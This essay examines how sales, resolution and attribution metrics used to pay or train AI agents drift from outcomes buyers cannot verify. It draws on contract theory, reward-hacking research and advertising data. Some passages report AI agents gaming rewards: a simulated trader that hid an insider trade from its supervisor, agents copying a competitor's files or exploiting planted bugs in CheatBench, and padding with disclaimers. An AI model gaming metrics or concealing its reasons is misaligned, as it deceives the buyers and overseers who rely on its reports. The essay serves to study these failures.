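# Commercial metrics that reward AI agents for outcomes humans cannot verify

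## What it means that an outcome cannot be verified

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. It may answer customers, buy advertising, set prices or place orders. The firms that build and buy agents judge them by numbers such as sales, minutes of use, closed cases or forecast accuracy. They use the same kinds of numbers to train agents, to choose between versions and, increasingly, to set the vendor's fee. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes outcome-based pricing as charging the customer for results, such as a fee for each transaction processed. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 23% of companies building AI products priced this way in a 2026 survey by the investment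 firm ICONIQ, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI now offers some major customers this option, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

An online shop might pay a vendor 5% of the sales that the vendor's AI agent "generates" by chatting with visitors on the shop's website. At the end of the month, the vendor's dashboard lists $200,000 of orders from people who had chatted with the agent, and the vendor bills the shop $10,000. The shop can match each order to a payment and each customer to a chat, and confirm that the chat came first. But it cannot check how many of the orders the agent generated, because its books would look the same if some of those customers had already decided to buy and only wanted to ask about delivery times. If $150,000 of the orders would have come in anyway, the shop has paid $10,000 for $50,000 of extra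 sales, a commission of 20%.

Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* explains why the company decided against charging a percentage of closed revenue for its sales agent, Fin. Too much happens between the agent's work and the signed deal (a poor demonstration, an outage, a budget cut), and tracking every deal would require deep integration into each customer's sales database. Intercom instead charges $10 per qualified lead, meaning a prospective buyer who meets criteria set by the customer, and calls this a proxy. This bill is easier to check because a salesperson can compare a lead with the criteria, but it remains unknown whether the lead would have reached the sales team without Fin. Fin itself applies the criteria, and Intercom charges only $1 for a prospect it rejects. The company therefore has a reason to prefer lenient verdicts, though this is not evidence that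 Fin's verdicts are lenient.

### Metrics, proxies and rewards

A metric is a recorded number that someone uses to judge, train or pay an agent. The true outcome is the result the buyer or user wants, whether or not anyone can observe it. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a true outcome nobody measures directly. For the shop, sales credited to the agent are the proxy and extra sales are the true outcome. A reward is the number a training program gives an agent after it acts, and developers often base it on a metric.

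Reinforcement learning uses this number to shape the agent's behaviour. The model assigns a probability to each possible next action and samples one, and a program scores what follows. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that actions with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable. This cycle repeats many times. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to (R − b) ∇ log p(a | s), where p(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, b is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which the parameters must move to make a more probable. What people want from the agent can affect training only through R. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes greets visitors as they arrive and sometimes waits until they have filled a basket. Waiting brings more credited sales per chat, because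 people with full baskets mostly buy, so training makes waiting more common even if it adds no sales. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Payment has the same effect, more slowly, when a vendor keeps whichever version of its agent lets it bill more.

### Observable and contractible results

Economists studied this problem long before AI, with people and firms as the agents. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, sets out the basic model. A principal hires an agent, whose action a gives the principal a benefit y = b(a) + ε, where ε is random noise. Because the principal cannot see a, the contract ties pay to y, which works only if the parties can observe y and a court can verify it.

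A client may know that a consultant's work was shoddy but be unable to prove it to a judge. A contractible result is one that the parties can describe in advance and prove afterwards. Research often meets neither condition, because nobody can specify an invention before it exists, and its quality or effect on profit may be impossible to prove later. For such cases, Hart and his collaborators turned instead to the question of who owns the result.

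With AI agents the trouble usually starts well before anyone reaches a court. From here on, an unverifiable outcome means one that the people relying on it cannot check, at acceptable cost, in time to act on it. This takes in results that neither party observes, and it makes verifiability depend on a budget and a deadline. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put both into one formula. The cost of verifying a task is

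c = w(S) × t / S,

where t is the time until the truth about the task comes out, S is the checker's accumulated experience and w(S) is the wage that such a person commands. A task counts as verifiable when c is below B, the most anyone would pay for the check. Experience cuts both ways here. Doubling S halves the effective delay, but if it more than doubles the wage, the check by the better expert costs more. The formula is a modelling assumption and not an estimate from data. It is still a useful way to see that a check can be possible in principle and never happen, because no one will pay for it. For the shop's extra sales t is infinite, and no budget helps.

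### Four reasons why checking fails

The shop cannot know whether a chat caused a purchase, because it cannot observe what the same customer would have done that afternoon without the chat. More data about that customer would not solve this. The shop can compare randomly chosen groups of customers with and without the chat to estimate the average effect, which is often enough to set a fee, but this does not show whether the chat caused any particular order.

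Foresight is hard to verify because the outcome comes late. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which a programmer sees within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose success may take years to become clear. The same delay applies to the advice of an agent that recommends start-ups to a fund. If the fund wants to train or pay the agent this quarter, it needs a measure that is available this quarter, perhaps the partners' opinion of the recommendation or the price at the next funding round. By the time the start-up has succeeded or failed, the fund will probably have replaced the agent.

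In customer service, the customer often knows at once whether her problem was solved, but the company may not. Suppose a customer asks why her bank charged her twice, the agent explains, and she closes the window. The bank's transcript ends the same way whether she got her answer or gave up. The consultancy Bain calls a resolved support conversation "observable, attributable, and contractible". That is a fair description of a conversation that ended without a human stepping in, but it is much less safe to assume it applies to solving the customer's problem. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, which looks at Zendesk, HubSpot and Salesforce, finds that the definition of a resolved ticket is open to conflicting readings and can favour the vendor.

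A person may be unable to verify advice even when she can see both the advice and its result. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent whether to turn her business into a limited company, and receives four clear pages on tax. She can read and follow the advice and see a year later what she paid, but she cannot tell whether a competent adviser would have saved her more. An accountant could tell her, but might charge more than the amount at stake.

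### Credence goods

Advice of this sort is what economists call a credence good, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods as a third category. Car repair is the standard case. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains that the driver can tell whether the repair was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary.

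*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three things that can go wrong. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem needs (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). Some evidence suggests that customers' ignorance matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also differ from other people in health, so a field experiment that Chiu and Karni describe gives cleaner evidence. Taxi drivers in Athens took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route.

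How a seller can cheat depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs but cannot see the work. A dishonest owner does the minor repair and charges for the major one. If the customer can inspect the replaced parts but cannot judge whether they needed replacing, the overcharging stops, but the owner performs major repairs needlessly if they are more profitable. The same can happen with fees for AI agents. A vendor paid only for successes has no reason to let the agent sit idle, but it has a reason to count successes generously. A vendor that charges per action and hands over complete logs cannot bill for actions the agent never took, but it gains when the agent takes more actions than the job requires.

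Markets can sometimes solve this problem without outside help. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will commit to prices that make honesty profitable if three conditions hold: customers are alike, diagnosis and repair are so closely tied that the customer in effect stays with the first expert, and either the customer can verify the treatment or the seller is liable for doing too little. Chiu and Karni find no equilibrium free of fraud when customers differ in patience and in the cost of a second opinion, and sellers have queues of different lengths. The two results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. More important for AI, every model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer surveyed assumed that either the treatment or the result was verifiable, and Chiu and Karni likewise let the customer refuse to pay when the problem remains. A person who takes an agent's advice and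 can judge neither the work nor the result is worse off than the customers in even the more pessimistic models.

Human sellers also show some restraint. In laboratory versions of these markets, people may cooperate moderately because of their social preferences, according to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). The paper treats how language-model agents perform in the same position as an open question and studies it in simulated markets.

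The comparison with credence goods fails in one respect. A mechanic knows whether a repair was necessary, and a warranty or a threat to reputation works by giving the mechanic a reason to be honest about it. But the vendor of the shop's sales agent knows no more than the shop about which customers would have bought anyway, so even a sincere promise of honesty does not make the bill correct.

### An exact figure with an unseen cause

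Profit looks like a counterexample because it seems verifiable. Suppose a trading agent turns $1,000,000 into $1,200,000 in a year. Nobody can follow how the agent chose its trades, but the bank confirms the balance to the cent.

Company boards face a version of this problem. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, they can see the share price but not exactly how the chief executive runs the firm. In the equation y = b(a) + ε, knowing y exactly does not show how much of it came from the action, b(a), and how much from luck, ε. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, pay should also depend on any further signal that carries information about the action, such as the share prices of rival firms, which help filter out luck common to the whole industry. If the market rose 18% over the trading agent's year, an owner could have earned $180,000 of the gain from an index fund.

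An agent's good result may come from luck, which is harmless, or from misconduct. Catalini and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and others in which GPT-4 worked as a trader in a simulated environment. It made an illegal insider trade and then hid the real reason from its human supervisor, without being told to deceive anyone. The simulation shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen on real trading desks. The profit from such a trade would still pass any check of the accounts.

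The definition works as long as the outcome is specified. If an owner wants only to make $200,000, that outcome can be verified. Most owners also want the trades to be lawful and to carry no hidden risk of ruin the following year, so for them the $200,000 figure is a proxy. A metric's precision therefore doesn't show whether anyone can verify the outcome it stands for.

### When a verification practice scales

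A verification practice is any routine people use to compare a metric with the true outcome, such as reading transcripts, calling customers back, or running an experiment. Many of these routines work for a hundred decisions but fail at a million. A practice can scale only if its cost per decision falls as volume grows, its accuracy holds as the agent becomes more capable, and no person has to judge every output.

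To illustrate the cost test, suppose a reviewer is paid $60 an hour and spends six minutes on each output, or $6 per output. Reviewing a million outputs would cost $6 million. Reviewing a random sample of 2,000 would cost $12,000, which is $1.20 per output if the agent has produced 10,000 and about a cent if it has produced a million. In both cases, the sample would estimate the overall error rate to within about two percentage points, as long as the reviewer can recognise an error. The reviewer cannot do so for the shop's extra sales, so reading 2,000 transcripts would be no more useful than reading ten.

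Human labour needs a separate test because reviewers' time is limited even when wages are low. Reviewing a million outputs for six minutes each would take 100,000 hours, more than fifty years of full-time work for one person. Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of good reviewers may shrink, since people become experts by doing the routine work that firms now give to agents.

Accuracy is the hardest of these to establish. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of a clumsy agent's errors may catch far fewer when the errors are fluent and well sourced. The log of caught errors would then get shorter, and a manager could easily mistake that for improvement. Using a second AI system as the reviewer avoids the wages and hours of a human one, but Catalini and colleagues argue that an agent and a checker of similar design will tend to miss the same errors. Their argument comes from a theoretical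 model, and how much it matters in practice depends on how alike the two systems are. Someone has to measure that on cases with known answers, and again whenever the agent improves.

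## How a useful metric fails when it is optimized

Firms usually adopt a metric because it tracks something they want. The case for expecting it to fail once a vendor trains or pays an agent by it runs as follows:

1. The metric differs from the true outcome.
2. Optimization favours actions that widen the difference.
3. The buyer cannot see the difference.
4. So gaming persists in deployment, when the agent works for real customers.

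Optimization here means any process that tries alternatives and favours the ones with higher scores, including reinforcement learning and a vendor's choice between versions of its agent. Each premise of the argument holds for some metrics and fails for others. People often shorten the argument to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That seems too strong, because read literally it would rule out every sales commission.

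### Harmless and harmful differences

A metric can differ from the true outcome and still be safe to optimize. If a dashboard overstated extra sales by half for every version of the shop's agent, the bills would be wrong, but the best version would still rank first. Optimizing the metric does damage when, of two behaviours, the one with the worse true outcome scores higher.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

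J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher on it than another but earns a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

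That safety disappears if the robot may act at random, as language models do. Cleaning only the attic, every time, earns 1 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible does not avoid the problem. If the agent must choose from a finite set of policies, some informative unhackable proxy exists for almost any true reward. A firm that restricts its agent to five approved scripts meets this condition, but its own metric is not guaranteed to be unhackable.

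Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The proof shows that a bad swap exists, but not that training will find it or that it would do much harm. Nearly every commercial metric is hackable in this sense, so a buyer who wants to know how much she could lose needs a model that quantifies the loss.

### How much a rough metric still delivers

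Suppose the vendor tries many versions of the shop's agent. Let V be a version's extra weekly sales compared with the average version, and let G be the gap by which the dashboard overstates V, which is negative when the dashboard understates it. The dashboard shows M = V + G. Assume that V and G are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

What should the shop expect of a version whose score is m? For normal variables, the best estimate of V from M is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of V and M divided by the variance of M. Because V and G are independent, the covariance of V with V + G is just var(V), while the variance of M is var(V) + var(G). So

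E[V | M = m] = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(G)).

If V has a standard deviation of $3,000 and G one of $4,000, the variances are 9 million and 16 million, and the fraction is 9/25, or 36%. A version that the dashboard puts $10,000 above average should bring in $3,600 more than average, and the other $6,400 is misplaced credit. The more versions the vendor tries, the higher the winner's score:

| Versions tried | Winner's score | Expected extra sales | Expected gap |
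|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,700 | $2,800 | $4,900 |
| 100 | $12,500 | $4,500 | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | $16,200 | $5,800 | $10,400 |

Optimization does widen the difference here, as argued, but it also roughly doubles extra sales. A shop that pays a commission on the score overpays by a growing amount, while a shop that pays a flat fee and uses the score only to choose a version gains from every additional trial. The best objection to the argument is that a rough proxy can still improve results, and under these assumptions harder optimization never makes them worse.

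Research on language models partly bears this out. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer, and then train the main model to score well on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a large reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for human taste and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The real gain from optimizing the small models grew roughly as

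√min{log N, K},

where N is the number of comparisons and K, the KL divergence, measures how far the optimized model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The formula fitted the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%), and the task behaved much like picking a winner among normal random variables with noisy information. The gains are real but slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log N, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Pushing K past that ceiling adds nothing and risks a loss.

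An earlier experiment measured such a loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxies on its verdicts. A language model then wrote up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and the proxy picked its favourite. The gold score of the chosen answers followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The score climbs until d = α/2β and then falls, and at d = α/β the whole gain is gone. The normal model cannot produce that fall, because in it the expected V always rises with M. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors broke its assumptions or that some other mechanism was at work.

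Some of their findings are reassuring. Larger proxies and more data improved gold scores, and a language model of 6 billion parameters overshot no more than one of 1.2 billion. But they could tell where the gold score peaked only because they could measure it. A shop watching its dashboard would see credited sales rise both before and after the peak.

### When extreme scores mean almost nothing

Much of the good news depends on errors following a normal curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one version in 1,000 has a tracking fault that credits the agent with every order on the site, adding $100,000 to its score and nothing to sales. The chance that at least one version has the fault is 1% for a vendor that tries ten versions and 63% for a vendor that tries 1,000. If there is a faulty version, it gets the highest score. Any version that scores above $50,000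 almost certainly has the fault, since a version without it would have to score ten standard deviations above average. The formula would predict $18,000 of extra sales at a score of $50,000, but the expected extra sales for versions that score above that are about zero, because the fault is equally likely in good and bad versions.

A heavy-tailed gap behaves this way however high the score. A fault large enough to produce the score is rare, but an equally large real improvement is rarer. A gap is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if V and G are independent, G has a tail of roughly this kind and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, then E[V | M ≥ m] approaches the plain average E[V] as m grows. The winner of a very hard search is then no better, on average,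 than a version picked at random, so the buyer gets no improvement, which is a milder outcome than "catastrophic" suggests. If the gap is instead thin-tailed, like a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound as m grows.

Developers commonly penalise a model during training for straying far from its original behaviour. This precaution can fail when the gap between the metric and the real goal is heavy-tailed. A model that occasionally gets an enormous score can have a high average while hardly differing from the original, so it incurs almost no penalty.

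It is less clear how often this occurs. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, with one ambiguous result on random text. They suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence between the error and the true value, V. Such dependence can do damage even when the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of V. For instance, if only middling versions have any error, every extreme score belongs to a middling version.

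Business data may pose a greater problem than reward models. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that capping a trading agent's reward would remove the extreme scores only by removing the agent's incentive to seek huge gains and avoid huge losses.

### Effort moves toward the measured task

So far, we have taken each version's V and G as given. But an agent that can choose how to spend its effort may trade one for the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) works out what this means for pay.

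Their home contractor can attend to speed, which the owner can measure, and to care, which she cannot. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total attention. If the contract pays a bonus α for speed, only extra time on speed raises his pay, so any positive bonus draws all his attention to speed. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even when the contractor does not mind risk. This result assumes he is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks.

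The result softens when the tasks are less perfect substitutes. If the measured task carries no measurement noise, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises its marginal cost. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If effort on one task instead lowers the marginal cost of the other, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 14. For example, studying the shop's catalogue might help an agent both sell more and advise better, and a commission would then be less harmful than the contractor's case suggests.

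Holmström and Milgrom cite patterns in real firms that fit their theory. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales force rather than use independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns support the theory but do not prove it, because other explanations could produce them too.

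An AI agent in training has no direct equivalent of a fixed wage. A constant reward always equals the average reward, so the R − b term in the training formula is zero and the agent learns nothing. The nearest equivalents are leaving the metric out of training and paying the vendor a flat fee.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. In this version, an agent acts as if it weighted a measured quality by λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one by only (1 − λ)w. Here w is the buyer's own weight, r is the weight in the evaluation, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. Unmeasured qualities therefore get too little effort whenever λ is above zero.

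They also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can fail in its own way. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and twenty give at least 210. A firm that writes two checks per tool would cover at most 36% of these with ten tools and at most 19% with twenty.

The proof is sound given its axioms, but it uses an ideal agent for comparison. When λ is zero, the agent in the model already does exactly what the buyer wants, so the model leaves out the reason for training on a metric. The count of things to check also gives trivial and ruinous interactions equal weight, so a firm that covers 19% of them might still cover most of what could hurt it.

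### Whether buyers notice

A vendor whose agent adds little should eventually lose customers, and that threat might deter it from inflating its metric. How well this works depends on the size of the exaggeration. Suppose the shop's monthly sales average $1,000,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the owner compares the year before hiring the agent with the year after. If months vary independently, the difference between the two yearly averages has a standard error of about $41,000. The dashboard attributes $200,000 a month in added sales to the agent, but the true figure is $50,000. The shortfall of $150,000 is more than three and a half standard errors, so the owner has good reason to doubt the dashboard, provided nothing else about the business changed.

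A more modest exaggeration would probably go unnoticed. If the dashboard showed $60,000 and the truth were $15,000, the shortfall would be only slightly larger than one standard error, even though the vendor would be billing for four times what it delivered. A vendor is therefore much more likely to lose customers over gross overstatement than over moderate overstatement, and any change in prices or advertising during the year makes the comparison even less reliable.

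Competition may not correct this. If a disappointed shop chooses its next vendor by comparing dashboards or credited sales in case studies, it will tend to pick one that counts generously. Reputation works better when customers learn the truth from something other than the seller's own metric, such as a bank balance or a machine that breaks down, and when they learn it soon enough to blame the right supplier.

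### Reward hacking compared with fraud, error and bad goals

Scores can be inflated for different reasons that need different remedies, and the score alone doesn't show which reason applies. In reward hacking, the system being trained finds a way to inflate its own score. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. The remedy is to change the reward or the training.

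Fraud requires a person who knowingly deceives. If someone at the shop's vendor adds fake orders to the monthly bill, an accountant can find them by matching orders to payments, and the shop can sue.

An honest measurement error can turn into metric gaming. Suppose a vendor's software double-counts orders placed around midnight, which raises the bill. Nobody chose the error, and a similar one might as easily have lowered the bill. But if the vendor tests ten versions of the software and keeps the one that bills the most, the version that double-counts has an advantage, even if no one at the company knows why it did so well.

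A metric may be accurate but measure the wrong goal. A shop owner might ask an agent for more sales and get them, then discover that the agent offered discounts so deep that every order lost money. Measuring sales better would not help her, because she should have asked for profit. This kind of failure can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking, since many people would say the agent gamed its instructions if she had obviously meant profitable sales.

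### How often agents cheat when researchers can check

CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues released in September 2026, measures gaming by current agents in cases where cheating leaves a trace. Most of its tasks combine an expectation of honest work, a planted clue that leads to a shortcut, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one set of tasks, the agent prepares client documents that must pass a quality review, and the review logs include the location of a competitor's finished version. The agent cheats if it reads or copies the competitor's content, but not if it only comes across the clue.

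The nine agents' average scores across ten categories ranged from 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78% (xAI's Grok 4.7). In most categories, the score is the share of tasks in which the agent tried to cheat, but one category measures how far an agent's probability estimates shift toward the user's views. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the client documents, while Claude Fable 5.1 and two other agents always did. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work and opened the file in its next step.

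Simply telling an agent not to cheat sometimes greatly reduces gaming that would otherwise persist. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 47% to 3%, but it cut the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only from 75% to 59%. The instruction can work only if the agent recognises the act as cheating, and asking shoppers about delivery times just before they pay doesn't look like cheating to anyone.

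More capable agents have not reliably shown more restraint. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than several newer agents and acted less often on the ones they found. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer agents, had the lowest overall score of the nine agents.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) found lower hacking rates in text games with planted shortcuts, averaging 17% across twelve mostly earlier models. Hacking generally became more common as the puzzles got harder. It also depended on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs.

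These rates do not carry over directly to unverifiable tasks, and it is hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. They may be too high because some CheatBench tasks leave no honest way to succeed. For example, the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts a planted wrong number. Small changes in the setting also change the results. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in another team's chess test so that it no longer asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15%. When they swapped the software that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 used to access its tools, its cheating rose from 42% to 97%.

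The rates may also be too low. Developers can find a stolen answer in a log and train against it, but they get no such signal when an agent takes credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted. The shop's agent could pass up all of them and still inflate its credited sales by talking mostly to shoppers whose baskets are already full, without opening a forbidden file or lying.

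## Revenue credited to an agent and revenue it caused

The shop credits its agent with whatever people buy after a chat, so the agent can inflate its credited sales. Advertisers have used similar rules for years, and researchers have checked them against experiments covering billions of ad views. The results give some idea of how much the sales credited to an ad can differ from the sales it caused.

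### Rules for assigning credit

Suppose a woman scrolls past a video ad for the shop's running shoes on Monday. On Wednesday she clicks one of the shop's ads on a social network. On Friday she searches for the shop by name, clicks the ad at the top of the results and buys a pair for $90. Under last-click attribution, the search ad gets credit for the full $90. Under multi-touch attribution, the three ads share the $90, either equally or by weights that a statistical model estimates from many customers' paths.

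View-through attribution gives credit to ads that people saw but did not click. Google's *About view-through conversions* explains that the last ad a customer saw gets the credit if she later completes a conversion, meaning any action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. People who interacted with another of the advertiser's ads do not count. The advertiser chooses how long after a view a conversion still counts, and a longer window usually produces more conversions even if the ad has no more effect than before.

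Advertisers usually summarise the result as return on ad spend, which is credited revenue divided by the cost of the ads. If $10,000 of ads get credit for $50,000 of sales, the return is 5. Every rule above gives the same total for the woman's shoes whether or not she would have bought them without ads.

Incrementality is the part of the total that the ads caused, which *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* (Lewis and Wong, 2018) defines as the expected outcome with the ad minus the expected outcome without it. Suppose an ad costs two cents to show and raises a person's chance of buying from 4% to 5%. Showing it to 100 people costs $2, and on average five of them buy. That is 40 cents per credited sale, but four of the five sales would have happened without the ad, so the one sale it caused cost $2.

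### The cannibalization rate

Some customers who arrive through a paid ad would otherwise have come for free, and marketers call this cannibalization. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, a paper from TikTok, measure it as

C = 1 − lift / attributed conversions,

where lift is the number of conversions with the ads minus the number there would have been without them. The shop's chat agent, with $200,000 of credited sales and $50,000 of extra ones, has a cannibalization rate of 75%.

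TikTok's own advertising for new users produced a similar result. In eight comparisons that Li and colleagues present as representative, attribution overstated the gain measured in experiments by 179% to 334%, equivalent to cannibalization rates of 64% to 77%. They withhold the overall size of the error as commercially sensitive, so the eight comparisons may not be typical of every market.

A high cannibalization rate wastes money, but a difference in rates between channels does more harm because it misdirects the budget. Suppose that each month the shop spends $10,000 on retargeting, which shows ads to people who have already visited its website, and $10,000 on video ads for people who have not. An average order is worth $100.

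| | Retargeting | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Credited sales | 1,000 | 300 |
| Caused sales | 100 | 250 |
| Cannibalization rate | 90% | 17% |
| Return on ad spend | 10 | 3 |
| Cost per credited sale | $10 | $33 |
| Cost per caused sale | $100 | $40 |

The owner now gives the $20,000 to a bidding system and sets it to maximize credited sales. For each $1,000 the system moves from video to retargeting, retargeting gains 100 credited sales and 10 caused sales, while video loses 30 credited sales and 25 caused sales. After the system moves $5,000, credited sales rise from 1,300 to 1,650, but caused sales fall from 350 to 275. If the shop earns $60 on each order before advertising costs, a monthly gain of $1,000 becomes a loss of $3,500. In practice, returns would diminish as the system ran short of past visitors to show ads to, so it might stop sooner, but every shift would still reduce caused sales.

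In the earlier example, choosing among versions of the shop's agent by a noisy dashboard still raised sales because the dashboard's errors were unrelated to each version's real value. Here, the error is greatest for the channel that causes the least revenue.

### How a bidder learns to find people who were about to buy

Software now places many of these bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes products in which the advertiser sets a goal, such as the most conversions at an average cost below some target, and a bidding agent adjusts each bid at the moment of the auction. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook's delivery system learns during a campaign which types of users are most likely to do what the advertiser wants, and gradually favours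 them.

Suppose a shop shows an ad to people in two groups and credits the ad with any purchase that follows it. Among newcomers, who have never heard of the shop, 1% buy without the ad and 3% buy with it. Among returners, who left a full basket on the shop's website yesterday, 20% buy without the ad and 20.5% buy with it.

1. The software shows the ad to 1,000 people in each group. Thirty newcomers and 205 returners buy, and the ad gets credit for all 235 sales.
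2. From this record, a model learns that a person who sees the ad has a 3% chance of buying if she is a newcomer and a 20.5% chance if she is a returner. Both estimates are correct.
3. The software bids in proportion to these chances, so it offers almost seven times as much to reach a returner.
4. It wins more auctions for returners and fewer for newcomers, and credited sales per ad go up.
5. The next record consists mostly of returners, so the model gets better at recognising people like them.

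If all 2,000 ads went to returners, credited sales would rise from 235 to 410 and caused sales would fall from 25 to 10. Nobody has lied or tried to exploit the shop, and the software does not distinguish customers who were going to buy anyway. The record includes no returners who did not see the ad. With a larger record, the shop could estimate the 20.5% more precisely, but it could not separate the 20% who would have bought anyway from the 0.5% whom the ad persuaded.

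Lewis and Wong, who wrote their paper at Netflix, say that these automated buying tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric". They propose bidding the profit on a sale multiplied by how much the ad changes the probability of that sale. At $60 of profit per order, the shop would bid up to $1.20 to reach a newcomer and 30 cents to reach a returner. If it used the total probability of a purchase instead, it would bid up to $1.80 for the newcomer and $12.30 for the returner. Estimating the change requires withholding some ads at random, which ordinary products don't require.

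Some of the bias would remain even if the software had no preference among users. Gordon and colleagues point out that people must be online to see an online ad, and people who are online are also more likely to be shopping there. For example, someone who is offline on holiday neither sees the ad nor buys anything online.

Advertising to likely buyers can still be worthwhile. If the ad raised everyone's chance of buying by a tenth, a returner's chance would rise from 20% to 22% and a newcomer's from 1% to 1.1%, so the software would be right to prefer returners. Whether a bidder does harm therefore depends on who is persuadable, and finding that out requires withholding the ads from part of the audience.

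### eBay's search ads

eBay did this with the ads it bought on search engines. People who click such an ad have just typed in what they are looking for, so many of them intend to buy already. If someone searches for "eBay" and clicks the company's ad, she would probably have clicked the free link to the same website a little further down.

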